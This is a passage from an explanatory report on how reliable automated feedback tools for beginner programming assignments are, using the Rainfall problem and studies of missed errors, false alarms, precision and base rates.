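# Automated feedback on beginners' programming assignments: how reliable it must be before teachers depend on it

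## What does an automatic tool do with a beginner's program?

Automated feedback software assesses a student's program and returns a mark, a comment for the student, or a summary for the teacher. It dates back to the 1960s and spread as introductory classes grew, because a teacher with three hundred students can't read every program in a few days. Older tools mostly run the program and check its answers. Newer ones try to identify the kind of mistake the student made or how they approached the task, and they get some of this wrong.

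The Rainfall problem is a good example for showing what automatic tools do. Elliot Soloway's group at Yale introduced it in the early 1980s, and researchers have set it to beginners ever since. The student writes a program that takes a list of daily rainfall readings and returns the average of the non-negative numbers before the marker -999, which ends the data. The program should skip any other negative number as a sensor fault. Versions differ on what to return when there are no valid readings. The version in *BugSpotter* (2024) requires the words "no rain", while a course at Aalto University in Finland required 0, which is the rule in the example below.

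Students find this harder than it looks. Seppälä, Ihantola and colleagues (2015), in *Do we know how difficult the Rainfall Problem is?*, collected earlier results, which ranged from no fully correct answers among 149 students to roughly half correct in the better groups. In their own three Finnish courses, 45%, 53% and 72% of students got everything right. Most faults came from awkward inputs, meaning lists with no valid data or with negative numbers. The attempt below is invented, but it has faults of those kinds.

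```python
def rainfall(readings):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for r in readings:
        if r == -999:
            break
        if r >= 0:
            total = total + r
        count = count + 1
    return total / count
```

Given the list [1, 6, -2, 4, -999, 4, 5], from Brown University's *Problem solving* lecture, the program correctly adds 1, 6 and 4 to get 11. It then divides by 4 instead of 3, because the line that increases `count` is outside the `if` and so also runs for the faulty reading of -2. The result is 2.75 instead of 3.67. The program also doesn't check for an empty record, so on the list [-999] it divides by zero and crashes.

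### Unit tests

A unit test runs the program on an input that the teacher picked and compares the result with the right answer. This is the most common kind of tool. Messer, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Grading and Feedback Tools for Programming Education*, reviewed 121 papers from 2017 to 2021 and found that two thirds dealt only with whether the program works, mostly by way of unit tests. Four tests on the Rainfall attempt would go like this:

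| Input | Right answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 6, 4, -999] | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| [1, 6, -2, 4, -999, 4, 5] | 3.67 | 2.75 |
| [-2, -999] | 0 | 0 |
| [-999] | 0 | crash |

The program passes the test on [-2, -999] by luck. It counts the faulty day, divides 0 by 1 and so gets the right answer. If a student fixes the counting line by indenting it, that test will start to fail, because the program will then divide by zero on that input too.

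On the Brown list, the student typically sees "expected 3.67, got 2.75", which is accurate but gives little information. One student may have typed the line at the wrong indentation. Another may believe that every line below an `if` belongs to it, however the lines are indented. A third may think that a day with a broken sensor counts as a day without rain. These students need quite different help, and the one who slipped needs hardly any, but no test can tell them apart because they have all written the same program. Johnson and Soloway (1983) similarly point out in *PROUST* that many different bugs cause infinite loops, so knowing that a program loops forever does not identify the bug.

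Passing the tests doesn't reliably show that students understand their programs either. Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023), in *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, asked 291 Aalto students two or three simple questions about the Rainfall programs they had just written, such as which of several words were variable names. All but 13 of the students had a final program that passed every test, yet 79 of the 291 (27%) got at least one question wrong.

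Test-based graders also give wrong verdicts when their tests are poor. A suite that checks only [1, 6, 4, -999] and [-2, -999] passes the faulty program above. Aalto's suite had four tests: one for stopping at -999, two for input that isn't a number, and one for the average. None specifically tested negative readings or a record with no valid data, though the task text mentioned both. *Automating Autograding* (2024) compared instructors' test suites with suites written by a language model and found that the instructors' suites passed 14.6% of the invalid solutions, or 1,260 programs. A suite can also reject a correct program because of an unexpected function name or output format.

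Challen and Nordick (2025) remark in *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* that students complain loudly when a grader rejects code they believe is right, but are quieter when it accepts code that is wrong. Teachers therefore mostly hear complaints about rejected code, and a term without complaints is weak evidence that the tests are good.

Their remedy is software that makes small deliberate changes to copies of the teacher's correct solution, such as swapping `<` for `<=`. It then feeds random inputs to the original and the altered copies until each altered copy has given at least one answer that differs from the original's. One of their exercises needed 21 inputs to catch all nine altered copies. Rainfall would need some help from the teacher, because random whole numbers will almost never include -999. Challen and Nordick meet the same difficulty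 in an exercise where only the numbers 88 and 888 matter, so the exercise's author lists the special inputs by hand.

### Rules and program analysis

Other tools analyze the code itself rather than only checking its output. PROUST, which Johnson and Soloway built for beginners in Pascal, stored "plans", standard ways of reaching a goal such as keeping a running total, along with the ways beginners get them wrong. It searched for the combination of plans that best explained the student's code. In one of their examples, the student reads a number and then, inside the loop, writes `New := New+1`. PROUST's comment addressed the likely misconception, which a list of failed tests would not reveal. It explained that the student seemed to be trying to read the next input, that adding one would not do this, and that the line needed a READ statement.

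This took a lot of work, though, because the same line could also be part of a counter, and PROUST had to analyze the whole program to interpret it. In 1983 it had knowledge of only one exercise, a version of Rainfall.

SIDE-lib, a Python library, instead works on any exercise because it checks code without reference to the task. *SIDE-lib* (Evans, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes 33 "symptoms", patterns in code that hint at a mistaken belief. One is writing `if ready == True` where `if ready` would do. The student may think the comparison is compulsory or may just prefer it, and it never changes the program's output. On the Rainfall attempt, such a library would probably report nothing useful, since the misplaced line is legal Python and is wrong only for this task.

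### Classifiers trained on labelled submissions

A **classifier** is a program that assigns a student's submission to one of a set of categories. A trained classifier learns to do this from a **labelled set**, a collection of student submissions that people have each labelled with the category they judge right. Its developers usually train it on one part of the set and keep another part for testing.

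In *Automating Program Structure Classification*, Crichton, Sampaio and Hanrahan (2021) classified Rainfall solutions by how the student organised the work. "Single Loop" solutions skip the bad readings while adding and counting. "Clean First" solutions filter the list and then average what remains, and "Clean Multiple" solutions filter separately for the sum and for the count. The faulty attempt above is a Single Loop.

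The simpler of their two classifiers turns each program into a tree of its grammatical parts, erases variable names and constants, and counts the changes needed to turn one tree into another. A new program gets the label of its nearest neighbour in the labelled set, and the teacher can look at that neighbour to see why. Erasing constants works for classifying programs by structure but would be a mistake when judging correctness, because `r == -999` and `r == -99` become the same tree. Their other classifier is a neural network that processes the program piece by piece and outputs a probability for each category, but it gives the teacher no similar program to look at.

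Whatever method it uses, the tool can only assign a program to a category that somebody thought of beforehand. If no one labelled any programs "counts the faulty days", the classifier will put the Rainfall attempt in another category.

### Language models that write comments

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes text in reply to a prompt, so it needs no list of categories. For the Rainfall attempt, it might write that `count` goes up on faulty days and that the student should check which lines belong to the `if`. It might also write, just as fluently, that the loop runs past -999, which is false. Developers can adapt such models to give feedback on programs. *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback* (2025) trained them on comments that students in a C course in Auckland had written about other people's buggy programs, including Rainfall.

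Models can also look for the false belief behind an error. In *McMining*, Al-Hossami and Bunescu (2025) gave models several programs at once, as if from one student, and asked for the false belief they shared. Their opening example shows why several are needed. A student's factorial function loops over `range(n)` and multiplies by `i`, which starts at 0, so the result is 0. The student may believe that `range(n)` runs from 1 to n, or may know better and have forgotten to write `i + 1`. One program isn't enough to tell which, but the same fault in several programs makes the false belief much more likely.

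*A Survey on Feedback Types in Automated Programming Assessment Systems* (Frankford, Antensteiner and colleagues, 2025) compared compiler messages, unit-test results and language-model comments with over 200 students at two universities. The students rated the unit tests most helpful but performed better with the language model.

Free-text feedback is awkward to test because somebody has to decide whether each comment was right. A language model that picks from a fixed list avoids this and counts as a classifier.

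### What the tool predicts, and who sees it

The categories fall into four main kinds. The simplest is whether the program is correct, and the Rainfall attempt is incorrect. A **rubric item** is a point in a marking scheme that is judged separately. Seppälä and colleagues split Rainfall into six items: stopping at the marker, ignoring negatives, summing, counting, handling the empty case, and averaging. The attempt clearly fails the empty case, but the misplaced line could count against either ignoring negatives or counting. People disagree about such judgments. When three of the researchers judged the same 30 programs, their agreement score was only 0.18. After a discussion, they reached 0.66 on 30 new programs.

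A **misconception** is a mistaken belief about how programs work that produces errors in a student's code, though some, like the one about `== True`, may not affect the output. A solution structure, such as Single Loop, describes the approach but not whether the program works. Of the four, misconceptions are the hardest for the tool to identify, because they are the student's beliefs and the tool has only the code.

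The harm a wrong verdict can do depends on who acts on it. The stakes are lowest when only the teacher sees the output. Crichton and colleagues imagine a teacher who labels some solutions, trains a classifier, learns that a third of the class checks its data late, and changes the next lecture. A few misclassified programs would barely change that fraction. The stakes are higher in **formative use**, where students see the feedback and are meant to learn from it, because a wrong comment affects an individual student who may not be able to tell that it is wrong. They are highest in **summative use**, where the verdict counts towards a grade.

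The same tool can serve more than one purpose at once. Aalto's four Rainfall tests gave students feedback on up to ten submissions and also awarded up to 95 of the exercise's 100 points. The whole exercise was worth 1.4% of the course.

### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose 200 students hand in Rainfall programs and a tool looks for one error, counting the faulty days. A teacher has also read all 200. The teacher's verdict on each program is the **reference label**, the human judgement against which the tool's answer counts as right or wrong. With invented numbers:

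| | Error is there | Error is not there |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool reports it** | 30 correct reports | 8 false alarms |
| **Tool does not report it** | 10 missed errors | 152 correct passes |

A **missed error** is an error in the student's work that the tool does not report, or wrong work that it marks right. A **false alarm** is a report of an error that isn't there, or right work marked wrong. The other basic measures come from the same four cells:

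- **Prevalence** is the share of submissions that contain the error: 40 of 200, or 20%.
- **Recall** is the share of real errors that the tool reports: 30 of 40, or 75%.
- **Precision** is the share of the tool's error reports that are real errors: 30 of 38, or 79%.
- **Cohen's kappa** is the agreement between two judges after subtracting the agreement expected by chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Tool and teacher agree on 182 programs, or 91%. Two judges who reported errors at the same rates but at random would agree on about 69%. Kappa is (0.91 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69), or about 0.71.
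- A **confidence interval** is the range of true values reasonably compatible with a measured figure, given the number of test cases. The recall of 75% rests on 40 programs, so its 95% interval runs from about 60% to 86%.

Some tools use **abstention**, which means they give no answer when their confidence is low and pass the case to a person. This adds a third row to the table. The table describes one class and one exercise, so it does not show **transfer**, which is how well the tool performs on assignments, classes or programming languages absent from its labelled data.

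A tool with many error categories needs a separate table for each. If it wrongly reports that the Rainfall attempt fails to stop at -999 and overlooks the error in the counting line, the first mistake is a false alarm in one table and the second is a missed error in another.

Studies use "false positive" in opposite ways, depending on whether "positive" means that the work is good or that the tool found a fault. In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), a false positive is a wrong answer marked right, which is a missed error. *Automating Autograding* uses the term the same way for its 14.6%. For Al-Hossami and Bunescu, a false positive is an incorrectly reported misconception, which is a false alarm. A "low false positive rate" can therefore mean few missed errors or few false alarms. The rest of this report uses "missed error" and "false alarm", whatever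 the original study called them.

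## What happens to students when the tool is wrong?

A wrong verdict harms students by affecting what they do next. The Illinois study by Li and colleagues examines this most closely for beginning programmers. It tested whether students learn less after a missed error or a false alarm, and why.

The students were taking an introductory Python and Excel course for non-specialists, with about 600 people enrolled. Some of their homework and small quizzes showed them a short piece of code and asked them to explain in plain English what it did. In an invented example, the code adds up the numbers in a list `x` that are greater than 10. "It adds the numbers above 10 in list x" is right. "It counts the numbers above 10" misreads the code, and "it goes through x and checks each number" is too vague. An automatic grader judged each answer right or wrong from its words and pairs of neighbouring words.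 It was about 87% accurate, which was statistically indistinguishable from the course's teaching assistants. Whatever the mark, students also saw model answers and sometimes a labelled diagram of the code.

For the experiment, volunteers from the course did either an interview or an online survey. Interviews lasted 80 minutes on average and had eight new practice questions, while surveys typically took 23 minutes and had six. In both, the software marked two of the questions right and two others wrong regardless of what the student wrote, and the researchers revealed this only at the end. Without these forced marks, some students would have seen no grading errors.

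The students then answered an altered version of every practice question. They received no feedback and earned 25 cents per right answer. The alteration usually reversed an operator, so that `>` became `<`. After exclusions for reasons such as failed attention checks, 29 interviewees and 36 survey takers remained, with 448 pairs of practice and altered questions. Two members of the team judged the answers by hand, and a third settled disagreements.

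A student who gets a practice question wrong will often get the altered version wrong too, whatever the grader does. The researchers therefore compared wrong answers that the grader missed with wrong answers it caught, and right answers that it marked wrong with right answers it marked right. Their statistical model adjusted for the student, the question, its place in the sequence, the student's confidence and the grade the student expected.

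| Setting | Practice answer | Mark | Cases | Later success, raw | Later success, modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | wrong | wrong | 94 | 37% | 40.3% |
| Interview | wrong | right (missed error) | 50 | 28% | 28.8% |
| Interview | right | right | 51 | 78% | 67.1% |
| Interview | right | wrong (false alarm) | 37 | 73% | 61.7% |
| Survey | wrong | wrong | 88 | 32% | 37.2% |
| Survey | wrong | right (missed error) | 52 | 10% | 16.3% |
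| Survey | right | right | 57 | 77% | 67.0% |
| Survey | right | wrong (false alarm) | 19 | 32% | 36.3% |

### Wrong answers marked right

Missed errors reduced students' later success by about 12 percentage points in the interviews and 21 in the survey. In 60% of the wrong answers that followed a missed error, the student had kept the practice mistake, sometimes adding new ones.

Part of the reason is that students look at feedback less carefully once they have a good mark. The researchers estimated that when the tool missed an error, students spent 20% less time on the feedback in the interviews and 32% less in the survey than when it correctly marked an answer wrong. Students in the survey spent an average of only 4.8 seconds on the feedback after being correctly marked wrong, and a missed error reduced that by 1.4 seconds. One interviewee, who usually skipped the model answers, said that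 without reading them their reaction would have been "Okay, sweet, I'm right."

Reading the feedback didn't always help. Even with reading time held equal, students were much less willing to admit a mistake once the grader had accepted their answer. In the interviews, students recognised their own error 73% of the time when the grader marked the answer wrong, but only 37% when it marked the answer right. In the survey, recognition fell from 75% to 20%. Interviewees compared a wrong explanation with the model answers and called the two "similar", apparently because the wording overlapped.

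The survey probably overestimates how much less often students recognise an error when the grader misses it. Survey takers could press a button to say that the grader might have made a mistake, and pressing nothing counted as agreeing with the mark. A student whose wrong answer was marked wrong could therefore be credited with recognising the error by doing nothing, while a student whose wrong answer was marked right had to press the button. The researchers also excluded 17 of the 36 survey takers from this part of the analysis because those students said they hadn't reported every mistake they noticed. But interviewers asked students directly whether their answers were right, and recognition still halved when the grader missed an error.

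When the tool missed an error, students who realised they were wrong had roughly three times the odds of getting the altered question right as those who did not (odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Extra reading time had no detectable benefit beyond making students more likely to notice the error.

Students also had little reason to doubt a good mark. On average they guessed that the grader accepted about 11% of wrong answers but rejected 37% of right ones (interviews) or 29% (survey). Li and colleagues had expected weaker students to suffer most from grading errors, but in the survey, missed errors more than halved later success both for students who expected an A (from 45% to 19%) and for the others (from 24% to 11%). The stronger students were also slightly worse at spotting a missed error.

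### Right answers marked wrong

False alarms had a less consistent effect. In the survey, they lowered the later success rate from 67.0% to 36.3%. In the interviews, the modelled rate fell from 67.1% to 61.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

When the tool marked a correct answer wrong, students looked for a fault that wasn't there, spending 34% longer on the feedback in the interviews and 133% longer in the survey than when it correctly marked an answer right. Some then changed a good answer. One interviewee decided that the words "from list x" were unnecessary, although the course required students to be specific about the input, and then got the altered question wrong for leaving out that kind of detail.

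False alarms do students less harm than missed errors. Across both settings, 23 students' answers went from right to wrong after a false alarm, but 22 of the new answers still showed a correct understanding of the code and were only worded worse. Missed errors often left a real misreading of the code in place. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that when the aim is for students to master the material, graders should be set to miss fewer errors, even if that means more false alarms. The course's instructors had chosen the opposite because students' annoyance at false alarms was much easier to see.

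Li and colleagues think the interviewees escaped most of the damage because they had to explain why they believed their answer was right or wrong, which made them reflect. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the survey result rests on only 19 false alarms. Six of those 19 students answered the altered question correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 54%.

### How far the Illinois result reaches

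The survey result on missed errors is the most solid of the four. In the raw counts, students got 5 of 52 later answers right after the tool missed an error, compared with 28 of 88 after it correctly marked an answer wrong. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. The interview result is less certain. The raw counts there were 14 of 50 and 35 of 94, a difference of nine points that could easily be chance. The effect is clear only after the model's adjustments, which may be wrong. The researchers couldn't assign missed errors at random, because the tool can miss an error only when a student writes a wrong answer.

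The participants were volunteers, and 68% of them expected an A in a course where half the class got one. About a third of the marks they saw in the survey were wrong, as were 38% in the interviews, compared with about 13% in the course. The high error rate might have made students more suspicious than they would be in class, in which case the study understates how often they fail to notice an error the tool missed.

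Because the errors were forced, the study measures only the harm per error. The total harm to a class also depends on how often errors occur. If 5 of every 100 answers are missed errors and each lowers follow-up scores by 21 points, as in the survey, the class loses about one right answer per 100 follow-up questions. This average loss is small, but it falls entirely on students who had misunderstood the code. The study doesn't show how long the harm lasts, since the altered questions came within the same session.

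Explanations of code may not be a good stand-in for code. If a weak test suite accepts the faulty Rainfall program, the student can still run it on a list with a negative reading, work out the average by hand and see that 2.75 is wrong. An English sentence can't be checked this way. On the other hand, the Illinois students always got model answers to compare with their own, while a student whose program passes all the tests may see only that it passed. So missed errors could be easier or harder to notice in programming exercises, depending on what the tool shows and whether students test their own work.

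*The Impact of Data-driven Positive Programming Feedback* (Shabrina, Marwan and colleagues, 2020) found both kinds of harm in a study of 27 students who were writing a program to draw a square spiral from ready-made blocks of code. A panel beside the program listed four objectives and turned each one green when the software detected it, using patterns from earlier students' correct solutions.

One student, called Azure, had a correct program after 2 minutes and 24 seconds, but the fourth objective didn't turn green because Azure had used a different block for turning than the earlier students had. Azure kept changing the program for another 12 minutes, broke it, and then submitted a second correct version, which the software also failed to recognise. Another student worked for 36 minutes beyond a correct solution. A student called Cyan saw all four objectives turn green even though the program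 couldn't draw the spiral.

These are hand-picked cases, so they don't show how common such episodes were, and 25 of the 27 students did end up with a working program. But the false alarms wasted students' time, which the Illinois study couldn't measure well. In a course with a deadline or a limit on submissions, losing 36 minutes harms a student even if they understand everything by the end.

### Wrong explanations

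A tool that writes comments can teach students something false, which a right-or-wrong mark can't do. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied this with a chatbot that taught introductory statistics. They planted specific factual errors in its answers, gave learners an online textbook and access to search engines, and paid them a small bonus for reporting problems.

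Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from the university where Li now works. Among the 177 participants, accuracy on the practice problems was 25% to 30% when they met the errors and 60% to 66% in a group that met none. Many checked the chatbot's answers only against what they already knew, which is little help to a beginner. As in the Illinois study, the errors were deliberate and the groups were not split cleanly at random. A learner who copies a false statement into a practice problem will also get it wrong, so the gap in practice scores is stronger evidence of reliance on the chatbot than of lasting harm, although the researchers also found that undetected errors harmed learning.

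*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study in mathematics. The 252 learners received either no feedback or feedback from a language model that was never wrong, wrong half the time or always wrong. Learners whose feedback was always right and those whose feedback was always wrong both gained more between the first and last test than learners with no feedback. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant gain.

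The researchers suggest that learners whose feedback was always wrong noticed the errors, spent longer on the problems and thought harder about them. These learners did spend more time and report more confusion. If that explanation is right, a tool that is wrong every time does less damage than one that is wrong often enough to mislead students but not often enough to lose their trust. But the first and last tests used identical questions, so the gains may partly reflect familiarity with them. It would be unwise to conclude that errors are harmless, because a tool good enough for a teacher to consider will be right most of the time, and students won't expect its errors.

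### Imperfect hints after a failed test

Even so, tools with a fair number of errors have helped students. Haldeman, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues (2021), in *CSF2*, built one for two Java assignments in a large introductory course at Rutgers University. PayFriend asked for the fee on a payment, with different rules for different sizes of payment. TwoSmallest asked for the two smallest numbers in a sequence that, like the one in Rainfall, ends with a marker.

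The tool relied on the pattern of tests a program passed and failed. For instance, a TwoSmallest program that starts both of its "smallest so far" variables at 0 fails on lists of positive numbers, because nothing in them is smaller than 0, but can pass on lists of negative ones. The researchers ran 20 tests on PayFriend and 30 on TwoSmallest, grouped the spring 2016 submissions by pattern, and read the programs in each group to find the error. They identified eight error classes for one assignment and seven for the other, and wrote hints for them. The hint for the zero mistake was to think about what happens when the inputs are greater than, equal to or less than the starting values.

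They then ran the classifiers on submissions from spring 2017. Three undergraduates who had taken the course reviewed the results, and one of the researchers resolved their disagreements. The diagnosis and its hint fully captured the errors in 91.5% of the faulty PayFriend submissions and 87.5% of the faulty TwoSmallest ones, and were partly right for another 5.1% and 8.5%, respectively. For the remaining 4% or so, the hint was misleading or made no sense.

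In one of the wrong diagnoses, the classifier reported a wrong formula when the mistake was a series of separate `if` statements that should have excluded one another. As a result, a payment of $2,000 was charged both the correct 1% fee of $20 and the 3% fee of $60 meant for smaller payments. A student who believed the diagnosis would have checked correct formulas, and might have used up one of the three submissions allowed without penalty. But the student would still have known that the program was wrong, because the tests determined whether it worked and the classifier only labeled the error.

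In spring 2017, students received only a red, yellow or green light after each submission. In spring 2018, they also received the hints.

| | PayFriend 2017 | PayFriend 2018 | TwoSmallest 2017 | TwoSmallest 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at first try | 30.4% | 22.5% | 14.4% | 22.5% |
| Solved after resubmitting | 11.6% | 31.8% | 9.2% | 28.8% |
| Never solved | 58.0% | 45.7% | 76.4% | 48.7% |

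The share of the class that recovered after a failed submission roughly tripled. It's fairer to look only at students who failed at first. Among them, the share who eventually solved PayFriend rose from 17% in 2017 to 41% in 2018, and the share who solved TwoSmallest rose from 11% to 37%. Even with hints, 46% of the class never finished PayFriend and 49% never finished TwoSmallest.

The comparison is between two different classes, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the hints. The 2018 class did worse than the 2017 class on its first tries at PayFriend, before any student had seen a hint. That may have left more students with small errors that were easy to repair. The share of students who never solved the assignment avoids that problem. It fell from 58.0% to 45.7%, but Haldeman and colleagues don't mark the drop as statistically significant. The drop for TwoSmallest was larger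 and significant.

The lights may also explain part of the improvement. A green light meant only that the program was on the right track, and many students stopped when they got one, although the instructors had told them it didn't guarantee a perfect score. In 2018, a student with a green light and a remaining error also got a hint, which made it clear that something was still wrong. Some students may have kept working just because they got a hint, whatever it contained. This fits the Illinois finding that a good mark makes students stop looking for mistakes.

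Of the 287 students who completed a survey, between a third and a half agreed that the hints were useful, and about two thirds wanted better wording or more information.

### Hints against generated tests

*A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026), a more recent study, compared two kinds of feedback within the same class, and errors were common in one of them. The study collected 6,693 submissions from 215 students in a Python course at an American university in autumn 2025, covering 43 problems in 17 weekly labs. Heickal and Lan released the data as PROGFEED.

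Every student saw which of the instructor's tests their program had passed. After a failed submission, some students also got a short hint in plain English, some got a new test case meant to make their program fail, and the rest got nothing more. The software assigned students to these groups at random within each lab, and students changed groups between labs. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap language model from OpenAI, wrote both the hints and the test cases. For hints, it was prompted to focus on one important issue and not to suggest code.

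The researchers checked the test cases by running them on a correct solution. Only 66% were valid, meaning the student's program failed them and the correct solution passed. Another 24% were wrong, because the correct solution failed them too. The remaining 10% didn't expose a fault in the student's program. For Rainfall, a wrong test might use the list [5, -999, 3] with 4 as the expected answer. A student whose program correctly stops at -999 and returns 5 might then break that part of the code to pass the test.

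Hints helped students more than test cases did. Students who received hints had about 2.3 times the odds of eventually solving the problem as students who received neither. For example, if 80% would have solved it without help, hints would raise that to about 90%. At any given attempt, students with hints were about 9% more likely to succeed. Test cases had no significant effect on whether students solved the problem, and students who got them were, if anything, slightly slower.

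The study can't show that the wrong test cases cancelled out any benefit from the valid ones. Programs that received valid test cases had higher pass rates than those that received wrong ones, possibly either because the tests helped or because the language model can more easily write a valid test for a program that is nearly right. Valid tests didn't reduce the number of further submissions. Heickal and Lan suspect that beginners lack the debugging skills to use a failing example even when it's correct. If so, tests would be a weak form of feedback however accurate they were.

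The quality of the hints is less certain than that of the tests. Another language model, GPT-4.1, rated 442 hints and labelled 92.5% helpful, 5.4% vague and 2.0% incorrect. No person labelled them, so a wrong hint would have counted as helpful if GPT-4.1 had missed the error.

The random assignment is also weaker than it sounds. Students got AI feedback only when they failed, so those who struggled most got the most of it. This also made the groups very uneven, with 4,067 submissions without AI feedback, 1,605 with test cases and 1,021 with hints. Heickal and Lan therefore describe all their results as associations. They did not measure whether students could later solve new problems without help.

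### Solving the exercise and learning from it

Help that gets a student past an exercise may not teach much. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) reports that generated hints helped students in an online programming course reach solutions faster, although the hints were worse for course material newer than the language model's training data. Faster solutions do not show how well those students would do on later work without hints.

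*It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026) followed an online web development course through three periods between September 2025 and June 2026, as the language model generating the feedback changed from o3-mini to GPT-5-mini and then GPT-5.5. Students who received generated feedback on an exercise did better immediately afterwards in several comparisons, though not all. But students were less likely to solve final-project exercises, where they had no direct feedback, if they had received generated feedback earlier in the same part of the course.

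This might mean that students had come to depend on the feedback, or equally that the feedback went to students who were already struggling. Only an incorrect submission could trigger it, and in the later periods students also had to opt in. When the researchers compared the same students before and after their first feedback, the changes were too uncertain to show which explanation was right.

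## Why is one accuracy figure not enough?

Developers often describe a tool by its accuracy, the share of submissions on which its verdict matches the reference label. Accuracy counts a missed error and a false alarm equally, although missed errors did more damage to learning in the Illinois study. It also depends on how common the error is. When an error is rare, a tool can be very accurate overall even though most of its reports of that error are wrong.

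### Rare errors

Suppose 1,000 students each hand in a program, and 50 of the programs show a misconception, such as the belief that every line below an `if` belongs to it. A tool gives the right verdict on 90% of those 50 programs and on 90% of the other 950.

| | Misconception is there | Misconception is not there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool reports it** | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| **Tool does not report it** | 5 | 855 | 860 |
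| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Detecting 90% of the 50 real errors gives 45 correct reports, but wrongly flagging 10% of the 950 cases without an error gives 95 false alarms. Only 45 of the 140 reports are therefore correct, a precision of 32%.

The tool's accuracy is 90%. A useless program that never reported anything would score 95%, because it would be right about the 950 students in 1,000 who don't have the misconception.

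A teacher who uses the 90% tool can find 45 of the 50 students who need help by reading only the 140 reported programs. Only 5 of the 860 programs that the tool passes show the misconception. But if the tool sent its reports straight to students, about two-thirds of those reports would be wrong.

To work out precision for any class, a teacher needs the recall, the prevalence and the **false alarm rate**, which is the share of submissions without the error that the tool reports anyway. Here it is 95 of 950, or 10%. It is easy to confuse with the share of reports that are wrong, which is 95 of 140, or 68%. The formula is:

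precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

The numerator is the share of all submissions the tool reports correctly, and the denominator adds the share it reports wrongly. In the example, this gives 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32%. The table below keeps recall at 90% and changes the other two numbers.

| Prevalence | Precision with a 10% false alarm rate | Precision with a 1% false alarm rate |
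|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% |

Even if the tool found all 50 cases, a 10% false alarm rate would mean that precision rose only from 32% to 34%. When errors are rare, nearly all the gain in precision comes from reducing false alarms.

Rare errors are normal in beginners' work. *Zero Shot Learning for Code Education* (2018) found that a few programs made up many of the submissions to exercises on Code.org, a site that teaches children and other beginners, while a very large number of others each appeared only a few times. In *PyMETA* (2026), Tang, Li and colleagues collected 48,646 Python submissions from 579 learners at a non-profit that teaches software engineering to Chinese-speaking women. Only 400 (0.8%) had an index error, an attempt to read a position beyond the end of a list or string.

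One model, CodeLlama-7B, was trained on the labelled submissions and chose the right one of 14 categories 91.7% of the time. But it found only 36% of the index errors, and when it reported one, it was right 45% of the time. These failures barely affect the overall figure because they involve so few submissions. Newer models, which worked from a prompt alone, reached 91% to 94% accuracy and did much better on average across the categories.

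### Hidden misconceptions in school mathematics

The base-rate problem also appears with real students. In *The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) looked for misconceptions hidden by right answers in school mathematics. For example, a student working out (−8) − (−5) may subtract 5 from 8 and put a minus sign in front because the question contains negative numbers. This gives the right answer, −3, but the same method gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the right answer is 3. A Rainfall program that passes the test on [-2, -999] by luck is a similar case.

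The data came from Eedi, an online mathematics platform, where students chose an answer to one of 15 questions and wrote a short explanation. Human raters judged the reasoning. The test set had 3,702 responses:

- 2,221 had a right answer and sound reasoning.
- 1,420 had a wrong answer.
- 61, or 1.6%, had a right answer and flawed reasoning. These are the hidden misconceptions.

Gemma 4 26B, a Google language model that can run on an ordinary computer, detected 51 of the 61 hidden misconceptions (84%). It also reported a misconception in 18% of the responses with right answers and sound reasoning, or about 400 students. So about 11% of its reports were correct, close to the 10.9% that Imran and Bulathwela give, with roughly eight false alarms for each real detection.

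Putting the 84% recall, 18% false alarm rate and 1.6% prevalence straight into the formula gives only 7%, because the formula applies the 18% to every response without a hidden misconception, including the 1,420 wrong answers. The answer key already identifies those, so the model's false alarms matter only among right answers. Of the 2,282 right answers, 61 (2.7%) hid a misconception, and with that prevalence the formula also gives 11%. Recall, false alarm rate and prevalence must all describe the same set of submissions.

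*Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a companion paper by the same pair, reports 4.3 false alarms per real detection for Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model with the same recall and a 6% false alarm rate. The 4.3 figure is only right if the 6% rate applies to wrong answers too. Among right answers alone, it would be about 2.6, which is the fair comparison with Gemma's eight.

BERT, an older kind of model, shows the opposite weakness. Imran and Bulathwela trained it on labelled responses, and it recognised every wrong answer and raised false alarms on only 0.7% of the students with sound reasoning. Its accuracy over the whole test set works out at about 98.9%, but it found only 57% of the 61 hidden misconceptions, which were the cases the study was about.

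| | BERT | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden misconceptions found | 35 of 61 | 51 of 61 |
| False alarms among right answers (approximate) | 16 | 400 |
| Precision (approximate) | 69% | 11% |

Imran and Bulathwela conclude that a tool working alone is not viable "at any foreseeable accuracy". That is too strong for BERT, since about two thirds of its reports were right. Its problem is the misconceptions it misses. Gemma found 16 more misconceptions than BERT but also raised about 384 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to a student after a report.

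Precision also changes from question to question. Two of the 15 questions accounted for 71% of the hidden misconceptions in the full set of 20,964 responses, because a common faulty method happens to give the right answer on those two. On the question 2y = 24, only about 6 responses in 10,000 hid a misconception, so a tool with a 1% false alarm rate would give up to 100 false alarms there for every five or six real detections. Precision on one exercise is therefore a poor guide to precision on another, even if the tool's recall and false alarm rate stay the same.

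### Agreement beyond chance

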